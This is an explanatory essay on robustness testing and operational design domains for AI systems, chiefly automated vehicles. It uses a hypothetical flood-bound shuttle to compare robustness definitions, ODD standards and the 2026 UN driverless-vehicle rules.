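# Target Circumstances and the Operational Design Domain in Robustness Testing of AI Systems

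## Robustness, target circumstances and the operational design domain

Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of operating conditions for which a system's makers specifically designed it. For a self-driving vehicle, that usually means certain roads, weather, speeds and hours of the day. The idea began in automotive safety, and engineers now apply it elsewhere. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), for instance, applies it to aircraft that land by camera. Anyone who tests robustness must also choose which conditions the test should cover, and it is not obvious that these should be the same as the ODD.

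A hypothetical driverless shuttle runs a two-kilometre loop between a railway station and a hospital. Its maker designed it to travel at up to 25 km/h, in daylight or dusk, in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, and on streets without standing water. During a storm, a drain blocks. The rain has eased to a drizzle, well within the limit, when the shuttle rounds a bend and reaches thirty centimetres of water. Should its robustness test have included a flood?

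The maker can reasonably answer no, because nobody promised that the shuttle could handle floods and so a flood test would not check any promise, but a passenger can just as reasonably answer yes, because the shuttle encountered the water regardless of its specification and had to respond somehow. They can disagree partly because the standard definitions of robustness do not settle the question.

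### Two definitions of robustness

Software engineers have had a definition of robustness since at least 1990. IEEE 610.12, a glossary from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines it as the degree to which a system or component functions correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Ladkin (2020), in *Robustness of software*, returned to this definition because counsel in the English litigation over the Post Office's Horizon transaction system had used "robust" to mean something else. Ladkin emphasizes the word "degree". One can ask how robust a system is, but asking simply whether it is robust has at best a derivative meaning.

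Whether an input is invalid depends on the range someone has specified. Ladkin's example is software that records patients' body temperatures. If the programmer declares a permitted range of 35 to 38°C, a reading of 34°C is invalid, and how the program handles it is a matter of robustness. If the declared range is 33 to 40°C, the same reading is an ordinary input. Ladkin also calls a computer fairly robust if it keeps working at temperatures or humidities outside those its manufacturer specified. On this older usage, much of robustness concerns behaviour outside the design conditions, and it would be natural to test the flood.

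The definition now common for AI appears in an ISO/IEC technical report on neural networks (2021), which defines robustness as an AI system's ability to keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) traces the phrase to a draft of ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI terminology. It also notes that a later quality standard, ISO/IEC 25059, changed "ability" to "degree", which restores the graded character that Ladkin cares about. The later definition still includes "any", however. The 2021 report deals mainly with changes in input data, but according to a note in it, the definition was kept broad so as not to exclude hardware failure and other circumstances.

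Read literally, "any circumstances" includes the flood, a landslide, a hacked camera and combinations of these, and nobody can test them all. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) observes that even inside an ODD, it is impossible to enumerate every conceivable driving situation. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) stress that evidence obtained under one kind of change does not establish robustness under every other kind. For example, an image classifier that stays accurate under random noise may still lose accuracy in fog. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, conclude that measuring overall robustness is generally impractical, but measuring resistance to specific, well-defined conditions is feasible. They compare a driverless train, for which fog and heavy rain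 matter a great deal, with a vehicle that never leaves a factory hall.

Requiring a model to show a behaviour robustly wherever it shows it at all also creates a logical difficulty, which Hornischer (2026) describes in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*. Here "robustly" means that the behaviour stays the same on every input within some fixed distance. If such small steps can lead from any realistic input to any other, the behaviour carries over from each input to its neighbours and eventually to all of them, so the model must show it always or never. For example, if the shuttle drives on a dry street and must keep driving whenever the water gets one centimetre deeper, it must also drive into a metre of water.

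This result rules out the strictest reading of the ISO/IEC definition, on which a small change may never alter anything the system does. It does not refute the definition outright, because the definition requires steady performance rather than steady output, and a shuttle that brakes at the right depth has arguably maintained its performance. Hornischer considers a probabilistic notion of robustness a more promising start.

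The standards bodies do not apply "any circumstances" literally when they describe methods. The workflow in the 2021 report starts with a statement of robustness goals. A draft from ISO/IEC (2025) on statistical methods repeats "any circumstances" as a general goal, but requires the assessing organisation to document the intended domain of use and the criteria for the "atypical circumstances" it will consider. The draft separates robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it, using the example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background chatter or a poor microphone is a challenge inside that domain, while Austrian German lies outside it. The draft adds that testing on Austrian speech does not imply that the system was designed for it. The result can still help users understand the consequences of using the system on such speech, which is close to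 the passenger's case for the flood test.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Vagueness* that the EU's AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness from high-risk systems but gives no metrics or thresholds. They also criticise the ISO/IEC wording as too abstract to guide an assessment, and want every assessment to answer two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". A European standard on the subject is at an early stage. In its entry for the robustness part of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards institute DIN gives August 2026 as the project's start.

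### Robustness as a relation

The two questions come from a fuller analysis in *Beyond generalization*. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue that robustness is a relation between several things, although "robust" looks like a property of one thing, as "red" is. A usable claim of robustness has four parts. The *target* is what should stay stable, and the *modifier* is what changes. The *domain* is the range of changes the claim covers, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move before the claim fails. A target is robust to a modifier if no relevant change within the domain shifts the target by more than the tolerance.

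They also put this as a formula. With their letters altered to avoid a clash further on, let B be the target, M the modifier, S the domain (a set of values that M can take), d a measure of distance between states of the target, and α the tolerance. Then B is robust to M if

d(B, B | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in S.

The notation "do(M) = m" comes from the study of causation and means that someone sets M to the value m rather than just observing it. For the shuttle, B might be the share of pedestrians it detects, M the rainfall, S the range from 0 to 10 millimetres an hour, and α a loss of two percentage points. The claim can be true without anyone making all of these changes, as long as the target would stay within α if they did. A larger α makes the claim easier to satisfy, and Freiesleben and Grote accept far less change in the target for a system that supports clinical decisions than for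 one that filters emails from fraudulent publishers.

This account gives another reason not to define robustness as stability under "any" change to a modifier. If a target stayed stable under every possible change, the modifier would not be a cause of the target, and robustness would hold trivially. The interesting cases are those in which a modifier such as rain does affect a target such as detection, but not too much within a stated range.

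The account also shows that the question about the flood is ambiguous. If B is "completes the route on time", no sensible engineer wants the shuttle to be robust to thirty centimetres of water, but if B is "does not endanger anyone on board", the passenger does want that. A maker and a passenger who disagree about the flood test may have different versions of B in mind, and they should agree on B before arguing about S.

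In this account, "domain" means the set of conditions a robustness claim covers. It is distinct from the operational design domain, although a tester may choose the same set of conditions for both.

Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, offer a stricter definition for AI systems, which they call circumstance robustness. It begins with Γ (gamma), a list, fixed in advance, of factors that should make no difference, such as sensor noise or sensor drift. Each factor γⱼ has a lower and an upper bound, so that lowⱼ < γⱼ < upⱼ, and R is the collection of all these bounds. A circumstance is one particular setting of all the factors. X stands for the system's inputs, Y for its outputs, and P(Y|X) for the probability of each output given an input. The system is circumstance robust if, for any two circumstances γ₁ and γ₂ within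 the bounds,

P_γ₁(Y|X) = P_γ₂(Y|X).

In words, the relation between input and output is the same wherever the factors lie within their permitted ranges. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that the system's average error then stays as specified. They pair this property with one they call sensitivity, which applies to factors that *should* change the relation. For example, a model of how the vehicle moves should respond when the road loses friction.

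Unlike "any circumstances", this definition requires anyone claiming robustness to write down Γ and R first. However, it demands exact equality where Freiesleben and Grote allow a tolerance. Even two bounded factors yield infinitely many pairs of circumstances, and no finite test can confirm exact equality across all of them, so in practice a tester will need something like α. The bounds also apply jointly. A claim that covers rain up to 10 millimetres an hour and sensor noise up to some level also covers both at their maximum, a combination that is easy to miss when testing each factor separately.

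### Target circumstances and the design domain as sets

Both accounts need a stated set of target circumstances, T, which are the conditions that a robustness claim or test is meant to cover. "Target circumstances" is a working term, not a standardised one; the nearest wording in the ISO/IEC documents is "atypical circumstances", in the 2025 draft. D is the set of conditions that satisfy the declared ODD. T and D divide the conditions the shuttle could meet into four regions.

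| Region | Shuttle example | If the shuttle fails there |
|---|---|---|
| In both T and D | Steady rain of 8 mm an hour at dusk, which the test plan includes | The maker's promise is false, and the test can reveal it |
| In D only | Drizzle with a low sun glaring off wet cobbles, which the ODD permits and the test plan omits | The maker's promise is false, and the test cannot reveal it |
| In T only | The flooded street, if the testers decide to include it | No promise about service is false, but the test reveals a danger |
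| In neither | A sinkhole that opens in the carriageway | No promise and no test covers it |

The region in D only is a problem on any view, because the shuttle carries passengers there and the robustness claim doesn't cover it. The dispute is about the region in T only. Setting T equal to D leaves that region empty. A tester can also extend T just far enough to include the moment when conditions stop satisfying the ODD, or go further and add hazards well outside it, such as deep water.

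Whether a condition belongs to D doesn't depend on how often it occurs. The flood lies outside D whether the drain blocks every spring or once in a century. The conditions that actually arise on the route form another set, the target operational domain, which can include a flood even when D does not.

### Three boundaries

"Outside the domain" can refer to any of three edges, and people often slide from one to another.

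People set the edge of the ODD for engineering or commercial reasons, and whoever wrote "no standing water" could have chosen a different limit. The edge of the training data depends on which inputs resemble the examples a learned component has seen, and an input beyond it is called out-of-distribution. The edge of safe behaviour depends on how the system performs in the world. For the shuttle, it is the depth of water at which the vehicle floats, stalls or misjudges the kerb. Nobody decides that depth directly, and finding it may take a test.

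These edges need not coincide. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* observes that a whole system's ODD boundaries do not always match the data boundaries that matter to a learned component. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) has separate terms for "in-ODD" and "in-distribution" inputs, and requires the system's architecture to ensure both. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during development, but could not grade many of the images in a clinical field study in Thailand because staff had taken them in poor light. People meant to use the model in the clinic, but the images taken there were unlike those the model had handled well.

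A system can also fail in conditions that both its ODD and its training data cover. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) depicts the ODD and the region a model has learned as overlapping areas, with holes in the learned region. One such hole is a traffic sign that the model failed to learn because its developers tuned training for the best overall score. Conversely, the shuttle may drive safely in conditions outside its ODD, such as five centimetres of water.

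Testers can define the exact boundary of safe behaviour for small, fully modelled systems. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) takes a controller that is safe in its expected environment and treats its robustness as the set of all deviations from that environment under which it remains safe. No one has a complete model of a city street, so testers can only estimate this boundary for the shuttle from samples.

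Some methods deliberately use the limits of the data to set the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) constructs an ODD by enclosing a region around sampled data points, which is attractive where no expert can write the conditions down. But an ordinary condition far from every sample then falls outside the ODD merely because nobody recorded it. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft blurs the distinction between data and domain in its terminology. It uses "out-of-distribution" both for conditions outside the intended domain and for familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions, such as when a speech recogniser meets 80% male speakers after its designers assumed an even split. Those speakers are all still within the intended domain. Similarly, a shuttle that spends a wet November in permitted rain stays within its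 ODD, even though the mix of conditions has moved away from its training data.

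## How an operational design domain is written, for vehicles and other systems

Whether the flood from the blocked drain lies outside the shuttle's ODD depends on what the maker wrote and on how readers treat anything it left out. Standards bodies have tried to settle both for road vehicles, with mixed success.

### The SAE definition

Most later documents take their definition of an ODD from J3016, in which the US-based engineering association SAE International also defines the levels of driving automation. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines an ODD as the conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic.

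SAE first issued J3016 in January 2014 and revised it in 2016, 2018 and 2021. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, traces the 2018 definition of an operational design domain to a 2016 US Department of Transportation wording, whose examples were road types, speed range, weather and daylight. A shorter SAE wording, probably from SAE International's *J3016* (2016), gives only "driving modes" as an example, and ACT Research's *What is operational design domain* still quotes it. The current definition is more informative but contains no list of conditions and no units.

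The word "designed" in SAE's definition matters for testing. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), usually known as ISO 34503, describes an ODD in its introduction as the conditions within which an automated driving system *can* drive safely. Taken literally, this would mean that if a shuttle mounts the kerb in permitted rain, such rain was never in its ODD, and no test inside an ODD could ever fail. Under SAE's wording, the rain stays in the ODD and the shuttle has failed within it. ISO adopts SAE's definitions in the body of the standard, so the looser phrase probably does little harm.

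ODDs matter mainly at levels 3 and 4. A level 3 system drives but may ask a person to take over, while a level 4 system must reach a safe state by itself. A level 5 system has an unlimited ODD. ASAM, an association that standardises automotive development tools, points out in its concept paper for the OpenODD language that an ODD belongs to a feature rather than a whole vehicle. A car with a motorway feature and a parking feature has two ODDs, but a motorway feature that works by day and by night has only one.

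### What the standards list

Writing an ODD requires a vocabulary. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) supplied one for the British Standards Institution (BSI) as PAS 1883. ISO 34503 is partly based on it, and BSI has since turned PAS 1883 into guidance on using ISO 34503, titled *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025). The PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 taxonomies have the same three branches.

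| Branch | Some of its attributes | Some thresholds in PAS 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | School zones, road types, lane width, junctions, tunnels, road surface, roadworks | Mostly categories; the author supplies any figures |
| Environmental conditions | Wind, rain, snow, fog, smoke, volcanic ash, light, radio and satellite connections | Day is above 2,000 lux and night below 1 lux; heavy snow cuts visibility below 500 m; a gale starts at 17.2 m/s |
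| Dynamic elements | Traffic density, pedestrians, animals, ambulances, the vehicle's own speed | None |

The attributes form a hierarchy, and an ODD that includes a general item also includes everything beneath it, so "rain" on its own includes a cloudburst. In ISO's example, if a system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, its ODD must state that limit. An ODD can also make one condition depend on another, for example by setting a top speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain, or limit how long a condition may last, for example by allowing up to two minutes of heavy rain.

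PAS 1883 includes the ODD of a real trial that the Capri project ran in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, away from public roads. It permits wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm an hour, and light or moderate snow. A checklist rules out flooded surfaces but permits standing water in "small depths only". The same ODD is also written out in sentences, which permit standing water without mentioning depth. Neither version specifies a depth for a tester to use. ISO 34503 now requires an objective measurement for every attribute.

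### Conditions that nobody listed

No author can list every condition, so an ODD needs a rule for those it doesn't mention. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), by the British innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, distinguishes two such rules. A *restrictive* definition lists what is allowed and excludes everything else, while a *permissive* definition lists what is not allowed and includes everything else.

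Suppose residents are letting off fireworks in the street as the shuttle approaches, and its ODD doesn't mention fireworks. The same ODD text can place the shuttle outside its ODD under a restrictive definition and inside it under a permissive one.

That simple version assumes that the underlying taxonomy has an entry for fireworks. PAS 1883 has entries for smoke and artificial light but none for fireworks. Connected Places Catapult and ASAM disagree about what a permissive definition implies when the taxonomy has no entry for a condition.

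| Where fireworks appear | Restrictive definition | Permissive definition |
|---|---|---|
| In the taxonomy and the definition | Inside | Outside |
| In the taxonomy only | Outside | Inside |
| In neither | Outside | Undefined (Connected Places Catapult); outside until someone adds them to the taxonomy (ASAM) |

Under ASAM's rule, adding a term to a taxonomy can expand a permissive ODD even though nobody has changed the vehicle or the ODD itself. The cloudburst in ASAM's own example is outside the ODD if the taxonomy stops at "thunder storm", but inside once a committee adds "cloud burst". For this sort of reason, Connected Places Catapult recommends tying every ODD to a single version of its taxonomy.

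ASAM recommends a restrictive definition as the overall setting. This is cautious about where the vehicle may drive, but it can make testing less cautious when testers use the ODD to select tests. Connected Places Catapult describes a search that rejects every stored scenario containing an element outside the ODD. If the taxonomy gains a new element, a restrictive ODD excludes it automatically, so the search rejects every scenario with that element, even if the vehicle could meet it on the road. A tester who sets the target circumstances equal to a restrictive ODD therefore also leaves out anything the ODD's author forgot to include.

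The terms "permissive" and "restrictive" are easy to confuse. Connected Places Catapult defines them as above but soon afterwards reverses them, calling "Motorways only" permissive and "not dirt roads" restrictive. It is safer to check whether an unlisted condition falls inside or outside the domain than to rely on the label.

Software can force an ODD's author to be more explicit. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents a template for ISO 34503 written in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. The template has no default for which side of the road traffic uses, so the author has to choose one. In the paper's demonstration, the program rejected a lane speed limit of 31 because the template allowed no more than 30. But the program fills in defaults for many other attributes when the author skips them. The ODD is restrictive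 in principle, yet these defaults can make it include a condition that its author never considered. The program also cannot check whether 30 was a sensible limit.

### The ODD among other operational domains

ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from three similar terms. An *operational domain* is any set of operating conditions, real or artificial. The target operational domain is the set of conditions where the system will be deployed, and the *current operational domain* is the set of conditions in the system's immediate vicinity at a given moment. An ODD exit occurs when the shuttle rounds the bend, because the water is then part of its current operational domain, which no longer satisfies the ODD.

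ISO says that the target operational domain will often be larger than the ODD, but a few lines later it says that the ODD can generally be expected to contain the target domain. These remarks are consistent only if the first describes ordinary practice and the second describes what a city would want from a vehicle it allows on its streets. When the target domain is larger, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk.

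ASAM compares the conditions expected in a hypothetical city with a vehicle's ODD. The city has traffic at up to 60 km/h and at any density, with rain, fog and snow, and no lorries. The ODD covers speeds up to 50 km/h, low or medium traffic density, and sun or rain, but excludes cyclists. The gaps are dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow, and ASAM concludes that the vehicle may not drive itself there. The difference in speed needn't be a gap, because a vehicle that never exceeds 50 km/h may still cope with others doing 60. A program that only compared the numbers could therefore report a gap where none exists. OpenODD version 1.0.0, which ASAM (2025) released in April 2025, can describe the ODD and all of these other domains.

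Sources still use these terms differently, however. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, lists the current and target operational domains as synonyms of the ODD. Under that usage, the flood would be inside the ODD as soon as the shuttle encountered it. ASAM's concept paper uses "operational domain" for the world as it actually is, a narrower meaning than ISO's.

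Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, tries to clear this up with sets. Start with the attributes that describe a vehicle's surroundings, and let V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ be the sets of values that they can take. With Shakeri's letters changed, the operational domain Ω (omega) is the set of all combinations:

Ω = V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ.

An ODD specification is a finite list of statements about the attributes, and the ODD is the part of Ω that satisfies them:

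D = {ω in Ω : ω satisfies every statement}.

The current operational domain is the combination c that holds at the current place and time, and monitoring the ODD means checking whether c is in D. For example, if road type can be motorway, regional or rural, and pedestrians can be present or absent, Ω has six elements. An ODD that allows only motorways without pedestrians contains one of them.

Shakeri concludes that "ODD taxonomy" is a misnomer. An ODD belongs to a particular vehicle and changes whenever engineers change the vehicle's sensors. The lists in PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 describe the surroundings of vehicles in general, so they are taxonomies of the operational domain. This seems right. Because these lists cover more than any one ODD, a tester can use the same attributes and units to specify conditions outside an ODD, such as a flooded road.

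In this model, a list of attributes can distinguish circumstances only by the attributes it includes. If fireworks are not an attribute, a street with fireworks and the same street without them are the same element of Ω, and no statement can separate them. When a specification doesn't mention an existing attribute, Shakeri's permissive assumption allows every value of it. Shakeri leaves statements about time, such as two minutes of heavy rain, for future work.

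### Finding the boundary by exclusion

Engineers still have to decide where to put the limits. *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles* (Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri) starts from the whole operational domain and removes the parts in which the vehicle would be unsafe. The method turns regulations and traffic rules into requirements for manoeuvres, and then turns those into requirements for the sensors. Engineers then check how each condition affects the sensors and exclude the conditions in which the sensors don't meet the requirements.

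The worked case is a system that keeps a car in its lane on a motorway. UN Regulation 157 allows the system to operate at up to 130 km/h, and at that speed it must detect what is ahead from at least 150 metres away. In the CARLA driving simulator, a camera alone reached 204.8 metres by day but only 135.0 metres at night. Adding a lidar, which measures distance by laser, raised the night range to 193.4 metres. The maker of a camera-only car must therefore either add a sensor or restrict the ODD.

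They choose to restrict it by stating that the system shall not operate "at nighttime up to speed of 130 km/h". This could forbid all night driving or only night driving at 130 km/h. The difference matters because the regulation sets different detection ranges for different speeds, and 135 metres may well be enough at a lower speed.

The case is a demonstration in one simulator and is presented as no more than that. More seriously, exclusion removes only the dangers that someone has analysed. An ODD produced this way is permissive in effect, because it includes everything not yet known to be unsafe. Narrowing the domain first is meant to reduce the amount of testing, which is reasonable, but the tests inside the remaining region then have to find whatever the analysis missed.

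### An ODD for the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle's maker now wants to expand from the loop between the station and the hospital to a whole city with a warm climate, using a faster vehicle. AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, advises authors to start with the road network and then add the constraints on it. The maker does this in six lines.

| Line in the ODD | What it leaves open |
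|---|---|
| City streets that the maker has mapped | How old the map may be, and which changes to a street are acceptable |
| Speed up to 50 km/h | Whether the limit falls in rain or poor visibility |
| Rain up to 7.6 mm an hour | The period and area over which to average |
| Visibility of at least 100 m | How to measure it |
| No snow | Whether old snow on the ground counts, or only falling snow |
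| No standing water | The depth at which a wet street becomes standing water |

Khastgir classes rain as light below 2.5 mm an hour, moderate from 2.5 to 7.6, heavy from 7.6 to 50, violent from 50 to 100, and a cloudburst above that. The new ODD's rain limit matches a class boundary, so it admits light and moderate rain, while the old limit of 10 mm an hour also admitted some heavy rain. Using these classes is optional, but PAS 1883 requires an author to state the averaging interval, which can affect whether the shuttle counts as inside its ODD. For example, ten minutes of rain at 40 mm an hour followed by fifty dry minutes average 6.7 mm an hour, so the shuttle stayed within its ODD by an hourly average but was outside it for ten minutes by a one-minute average.

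Visibility has a similar problem. PAS 1883 warns that it relates to human sight and applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, so 100 metres of visibility may indicate little about how well a radar will work. The figure is plausible, since the shuttle needs about 46 metres to stop from 50 km/h, assuming one second to react and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared.

The line about water is the most awkward. PAS 1883 lists "standing water" and "flooded roadways" as separate conditions. Standing water collects in a dip in the road, while a road floods when more water arrives than the drains can remove. Read strictly, the line doesn't cover the flood at the blocked drain, and a permissive reading would put that flood inside the ODD. The maker means the line to cover both conditions and should have named both.

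"Warm city" describes the target operational domain and is not a line in the ODD. Because the city is warm, the maker loses little business by excluding snow.

The table doesn't mention light or other road users, so what it allows depends on the rule for unlisted conditions. A restrictive reading excludes anything that is in the taxonomy but not in the definition. This rules out daylight, night, cars and pedestrians, so the shuttle may never drive. A permissive reading lets it drive at midnight, without street lights and with cattle on the road. A sensible reader would assume something in between, but a tester should not have to guess. The mapped area complicates this, because under ISO 34503 allowing a zone also allows everything inside it that isn't explicitly excluded. A largely restrictive ODD can therefore be permissive wherever it relies on a map.

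Connected Places Catapult also suggests checking that an ODD contains only conditions that one can predict before the vehicle commits to entering them. By this standard, a motorway ODD that excludes being overtaken is unreasonable, since another driver could overtake at any moment. "No snow" is reasonable in a warm city with a weather forecast. "No standing water" is doubtful, because a drain can block while the vehicle is already on its way.

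In 2019, Koopman and Fratrik, in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, published a list of factors that they had found relevant in their work on autonomous vehicles and that simple ODDs tend to omit. Several apply to the shuttle:

- **Terrain:** The six lines have no limit on slope or friction, so a steep cobbled street in permitted rain is undecided.
- **Sensor noise:** Glare and electromagnetic interference don't appear. A low sun can blind a camera while visibility is excellent.
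- **Infrastructure and local custom:** Traffic lights may fail, and drivers may wave each other through a junction in a way peculiar to the city.
- **Communications:** If the shuttle depends on a remote operator, a slow or missing connection matters as much as rain.
- **Fresh data:** Roadworks can make a mapped street unlike its map overnight.
- **Rare events:** The maker has not decided whether a police stop is rare but in scope, or out of scope.

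Koopman and Fratrik's item on differences between countries does not apply, because the shuttle serves one city. They still expect the list to be incomplete.

Koopman and Fratrik classify floods as temporary obstacles, alongside landslides and fallen power lines, and put street festivals and parades among other road users. A vehicle may have to detect and respond to these objects *within* its ODD, although a maker can rule some of them out. In PAS 1883, however, a flooded roadway is a surface condition that an ODD can exclude. A flood test may therefore count as inside or outside the domain depending on which list the author uses. Koopman and Fratrik avoid this problem, at least in principle, by requiring the maker either to declare each combination of conditions, objects, manoeuvres and faults out of scope or to ensure that the system handles it appropriately.

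### Aircraft, trains, ships and farm machines

Aviation engineers divide a system into layers and must decide which part of its domain concerns each layer. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) uses "operational domain" for the conditions they start with and "operational design domain" (ODD) for what they assign to each layer. In road standards, by contrast, the ODD belongs to the driving feature as a whole. For an aircraft that lands by camera, the operational domain might include fog and runway length, while the learned component's ODD might cover contrast and the size of the runway in the image. According to the paper, engineers understand how to divide the domain less well for layers with learned components than for conventional ones.

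Rabe (2026) counts 72 objectives for approving systems with machine learning in publications from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), but finds that there is still no comprehensive approach across industries. A list of conditions may also be the wrong kind of description for a learned component. Ryan and McDermid (2024) observe in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that people write operating domains from their own understanding of what varies. A pilot would list fog and darkness, but might not think of the texture of the grass beside the runway, which an image classifier may rely on.

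An ODD looks easier to write for a railway, because a train can't leave its track and the operator controls much of what is beside it. Skoglund and colleagues, who plan an ODD for forestry, cite work by Tonk and colleagues that adapted the ODD to the remote driving of trains. An ODD for a ship could keep the three branches, but most of the scenery would have to change. Water depth, currents and shipping channels would replace lanes and kerbs, and wave height would be added to the weather conditions.

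A road taxonomy doesn't cover the work a farm machine does. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a machine both drives and works, and that each process has its own limits. For example, a combine harvester might drive safely across a damp field where the crop is too wet to harvest. Its ODD therefore needs attributes for the crop and soil as well as for obstacles and slopes, and a tester has to know which process each limit protects.

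### Command software and general AI models

These machines all move through physical surroundings, and many of the conditions that affect them can be measured. An ODD is harder to write for software that helps a military headquarters plan an operation. It could list the number of military units the software can track, the kinds of terrain and the slowest acceptable data link. But the enemy's behaviour is also an operating condition. Unlike the weather in a shuttle's ODD, it can be changed deliberately, and the enemy has a reason to make it unlike anything on the list.

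For a general AI model, such as a language model that answers whatever people type, some conditions are easy to write down, including the languages it supports, the longest input it accepts and the tools it may use. A narrow language system can have a usable domain, as the ISO/IEC draft shows with its example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. But for a general model, the most important condition is usually the request itself, and requests have no agreed taxonomy. Someone could limit a model to "medical questions", but a question about a recipe becomes medical if the cook is diabetic, and the model may have no way to detect that.

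The rules for unlisted conditions still apply. A restrictive ODD would list the permitted tasks, which is feasible for a model that only summarises insurance claims. A permissive one would list the forbidden tasks and allow everything else, including uses that nobody has thought of yet. Koopman and Fratrik point out that a limited ODD removes many items from a vehicle maker's list. The maker of a general model can shorten its list this way only by giving up much of the model's generality.

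## The case for testing inside the declared domain and at its exit

With a written ODD, the shuttle's maker can better answer the passenger who wanted a flood test. The ODD excludes standing water, so the maker can argue that testers need only check the conditions it permits, the limits of those conditions, and what the shuttle does when it crosses a limit. Vehicle regulators have adopted much of this view, though perhaps less than its supporters would like. A separate statistical argument also supports it.

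### Why the scope of a claim should limit the tests

A safety claim has to cover a stated set of conditions. UN Regulation 157, on motorway lane-keeping, requires freedom from unreasonable risk "within the functional design domain and declared boundaries" (quoted by DGITM). UN Regulation 171 (reproduced by EUR-Lex) contrasts driver assistance with an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task. By definition, an ADS can manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD without the driver's help. Neither text covers a flooded street, so a flood test would not check any claim. The tester would also have to invent a pass criterion, because nobody has specified how well the shuttle should drive there.

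A tester could also keep adding conditions from outside an ODD indefinitely. After the flood could come a sinkhole, then cattle, then combinations of these. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, raised a similar worry about a draft of the new UN rules. The draft required makers to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations but gave no guidance on how many scenarios were enough, which the Alliance thought would "effectively create an infinite test space".

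Without a way to protect the passenger outside the domain, this argument would be little more than an excuse for testing less. According to Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain*, a predefined fallback can safely handle an ODD exit that the system reliably detects. A fallback is whatever the system or a person does when the system can no longer continue as designed. If Fraunhofer is right, testers don't need to know how the shuttle would drive in each excluded condition, because it should not be driving in any of them. The shuttle should respond in roughly the same way to all of them, by noticing the problem and stopping somewhere safe. Testers would check, for example, that it stops before the water.

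This also focuses testing on the conditions passengers are likely to encounter. A day spent driving the shuttle through water on the test track can't be spent testing it in low sun and on wet cobbles, which the ODD permits and it may meet every week.

Much of this seems right to methodical engineers and passengers, but the argument depends on systems reliably detecting when they leave the ODD, and whether they do is an empirical question. The point about an infinite test space is also weaker than it looks. The Alliance's complaint was about foreseeable situations in general, most of which are inside the ODD. Nobody can enumerate the situations inside an ODD either, so limiting the scope makes the problem smaller but not finite.

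Stopping tests at the declared domain also gives manufacturers an incentive to define it narrowly. AVSC regards the ODD as part of a product's design, which the manufacturer defines and outsiders cannot specify beyond setting legal limits. The Alliance rightly argues that manufacturers already have good reason to define the ODD precisely, since a loose definition means more validation work. But they can also reduce that work by excluding a condition from the ODD, even though the condition still occurs on the street.

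### What the 2026 UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The first of the two instruments, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. Each country decides whether to put it into national law. The second, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement on approving vehicles and recognising other countries' approvals. It is not yet in force. The parties have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026).

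The maker has to describe the ODD. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says the January draft of the global regulation required the description to include geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other road users. The description must also cover links between these items. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the official guidance, would clarify that these links can also hold between particular values. For example, the shuttle's top speed might depend on the rain only once the rain is moderate.

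According to a summary of the draft by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026), the system must then manage the limits of its ODD safely and, where necessary, bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. This is the stable, usually stopped, state that a fallback is meant to reach. The UN's working papers call it a "mitigated" risk condition. The rules distinguish features that can ask a person in the vehicle to take over from features that cannot. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed that, after an ODD exit, both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

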